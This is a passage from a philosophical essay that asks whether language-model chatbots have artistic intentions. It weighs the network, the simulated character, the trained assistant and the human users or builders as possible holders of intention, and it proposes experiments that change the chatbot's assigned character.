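Sampling doesn't show that a model lacks intentions, because the random draw isn't evidence about what produced the probabilities. Inferring otherwise is close to what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy", which is to conclude that a model only predicts tokens because that is what it was trained to do. The claim about inner life is a separate argument. If artistic intention requires feeling, evidence of planning can't establish it, but then the argument depends on whether models feel anything, and sampling has no bearing on that.

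Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros offer a more careful sceptical argument in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They hold that an autonomous agent must produce and maintain itself through its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be a lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium does all this in a modest way, since it dies if it stops taking in food. A language model, which they call "a library-that-talks", has the same weights after it writes a poem as before, gets its goals from other people, and normally waits for a prompt.

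These differences between models and living things are real, but they count against intention only if everything that intends must also be autonomous in this demanding sense. None of the main theories of intention includes that condition. A clerk who files papers as instructed intends to file them, even though someone else set the goal. So the fact that a goal came from someone else doesn't by itself rule out intention. The example doesn't prove that a system could have borrowed goals and nothing else, because the clerk also has other goals and a body to look after.

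Many philosophers who deny that models can be artists do so because they think models lack intentions. Williams and five colleagues question whether models do lack them in "Artificial Artists and their Intentions". According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, they distinguish three kinds of intention that authorship might require and argue that all three may arise in at least some models. This removes a quick argument against machine artists, but it doesn't show that there are any, because the claim is only about what may be true.

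### Four possible holders

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a strange poem and it writes "The moon hung like a wound". Suppose also that some state in the network had already represented an image of injury and shaped the line. Whose intention would that state be?

Anyone persuaded by the couplet experiments would naturally attribute the intentions to **the network**, because the state is in the network. But Frankish points out in a note that "the model" could mean the abstract design, a copy running on a particular machine, or the activity of that copy during one conversation. An abstract design can't cause anything, which leaves the other two. The same copy may be writing a speech supporting a proposal for one user and a speech opposing it for another. If a single agent intended both speeches to succeed, its intentions would be inconsistent in the way Bratman rules out. Treating each conversation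 as a separate agent avoids this problem, but those agents would exist for only a few minutes.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a different division, connecting questions about representation mainly with the network and questions about action mainly with the chatbot, which includes the sampler. The draw that picked "wound" happened outside the network but inside the chatbot. Even if the whole chatbot is the agent, that doesn't make the draw a choice, just as a tremor in a painter's hand doesn't make the brushstroke intentional.

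**The character.** In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus compared a base model to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens in a world without wanting anything, though creatures in that world may have wants. In the same way, a model can produce text in the voice of a scheming politician or a lonely child without being either. A related proposal is that a model sometimes infers, roughly and incompletely, what the writer of a text believes, wants and intends, and uses this to predict what comes next. The represented intention then affects the text much as a real writer's intention would.

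A model need not settle on one character before it writes. Imagine that after "The moon hung like a", a network gives a probability of 0.2 to the writer being a grim poet, who would write "wound" 45% of the time, and 0.8 to a more conventional poet, who would do so 1.25% of the time:

probability of "wound" = 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.10

If the sampler draws "wound", the probability of the grim poet rises to 0.09 ÷ 0.10, or 0.9. The next lines will probably be grim too, and a reader will see a poet with a consistent purpose. But the conventional poet was four times as likely before the draw, so the random number helped determine the poet as well as the word.

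Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described a real case of this kind in a 2023 paper on role play. A chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and his colleagues recommend saying that a chatbot plays the part of someone with beliefs and goals, which allows ordinary language without implying that the model has them.

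One could object that a character's intentions are fictional. Hamlet intends to avenge his father, but nobody in the theatre does. Yet the playwright represented Hamlet's intention and chose words to suit it, and he also had intentions of his own about the play. A network might represent a character's aim without having an aim of its own like the playwright's. Theories of intention differ on whether that would be enough for the network to have an intention. On Bratman's theory, a represented aim that persists, guides the choice of means and rules out alternatives would be hard to distinguish from a real intention. A defender of the belief view would still require the network to represent the act as its own.

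**The trained assistant.** A base model switches easily between characters, but post-training makes one character the default and adjusts the network based on what that character writes. On the reading that Asvin G. and Lindsey call enaction, the trained model no longer simulates an assistant but acts as one. They found that post-trained models become more certain when continuing their own text, which gives this reading some support. Similarly, an actor who did nothing but play a doctor, had a doctor's training and treated real patients would be a doctor, even though the job began as acting.

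An assistant can still play other characters when a user asks, and its greater certainty in this comparison might come from a familiar style. Supporting this reading would require evidence that the assistant's aims still affect what it writes while it plays someone else.

Perhaps the only intentions belong to people. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) considers whether the intention behind a model's text could come from whoever operates or built the model. The paper treats an official who uses a chatbot as a tool to help draft a law as the law's author. Our user could similarly claim to be the poem's author, having asked for something strange and decided to keep it.

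But none of the people involved intended the word "wound". The user wanted a strange poem, the raters wanted striking ones, and the poets in the training text were writing about other moons. If a diner asks for a surprising dessert and gets figs with black pepper, the diner intended a surprise and the cook intended the figs. If a machine picked the ingredients, the diner still intended a surprise, but perhaps nobody intended the figs. Similarly, people's intentions can explain why a strange poem exists and who should answer for it, even if nobody intended the particular image.

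### Changing the character and keeping the request

The four answers lead to different expectations about an experiment in which the user again asks for a strange poem, but the chatbot now has a standing instruction to write as a cheerful nursery-school teacher.

| Holder | What should stay the same | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| The network | An aim or preference that appears in every voice | The wording that expresses it |
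| The character | The strangeness, because the request is the same | The image and its purpose, perhaps to a moon like a lost balloon |
| The trained assistant | The assistant's own aims, such as helping this user | The image, which the assistant now picks to suit the part |
| People | The strangeness the user wants and any qualities the raters rewarded in every voice | Whatever the author of the new instruction wanted changed |

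In the calculation with two poets, suppose the instruction lowers the grim poet's probability from 0.2 to 0.01. If the characters fully explain the probability of "wound", it should fall from 0.10 to about 0.017. If it stayed near 0.10 in many different voices, that would suggest a cause other than the characters. The cause could be an aim of the network's or a habit left by training, and the earlier test of forbidding the word would help to distinguish the two.

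If "wound" is replaced by a balloon, the result fits the character view, but it also fits an assistant that is playing its part well. A test could separate the two explanations by giving the character an aim that conflicts with the assistant's. For example, the instruction could describe a poet who wants to frighten every reader, and the user could mention being easily upset by images of injury. The poem should exploit that sensitivity if the intention is the character's, whereas if it is the assistant's, the poem should become gentler or the chatbot should step out of the part. Researchers should run the same script on the base model, because if its poem also became gentler, that would suggest that the gentleness came from the training text.

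The view that only people have intentions is the hardest to test in this way. People wrote the chatbot's instructions and training text and chose its rewards, so whatever it writes, a defender of the view can always find a person whose wishes fit the result. An experiment could count against this view only if it found an aim that none of those people had. The chatbot would have to keep returning to images of injury in every voice it wrote in, and find new ones when users forbade the old, even though no instruction, reward or common pattern in its training text favoured them.
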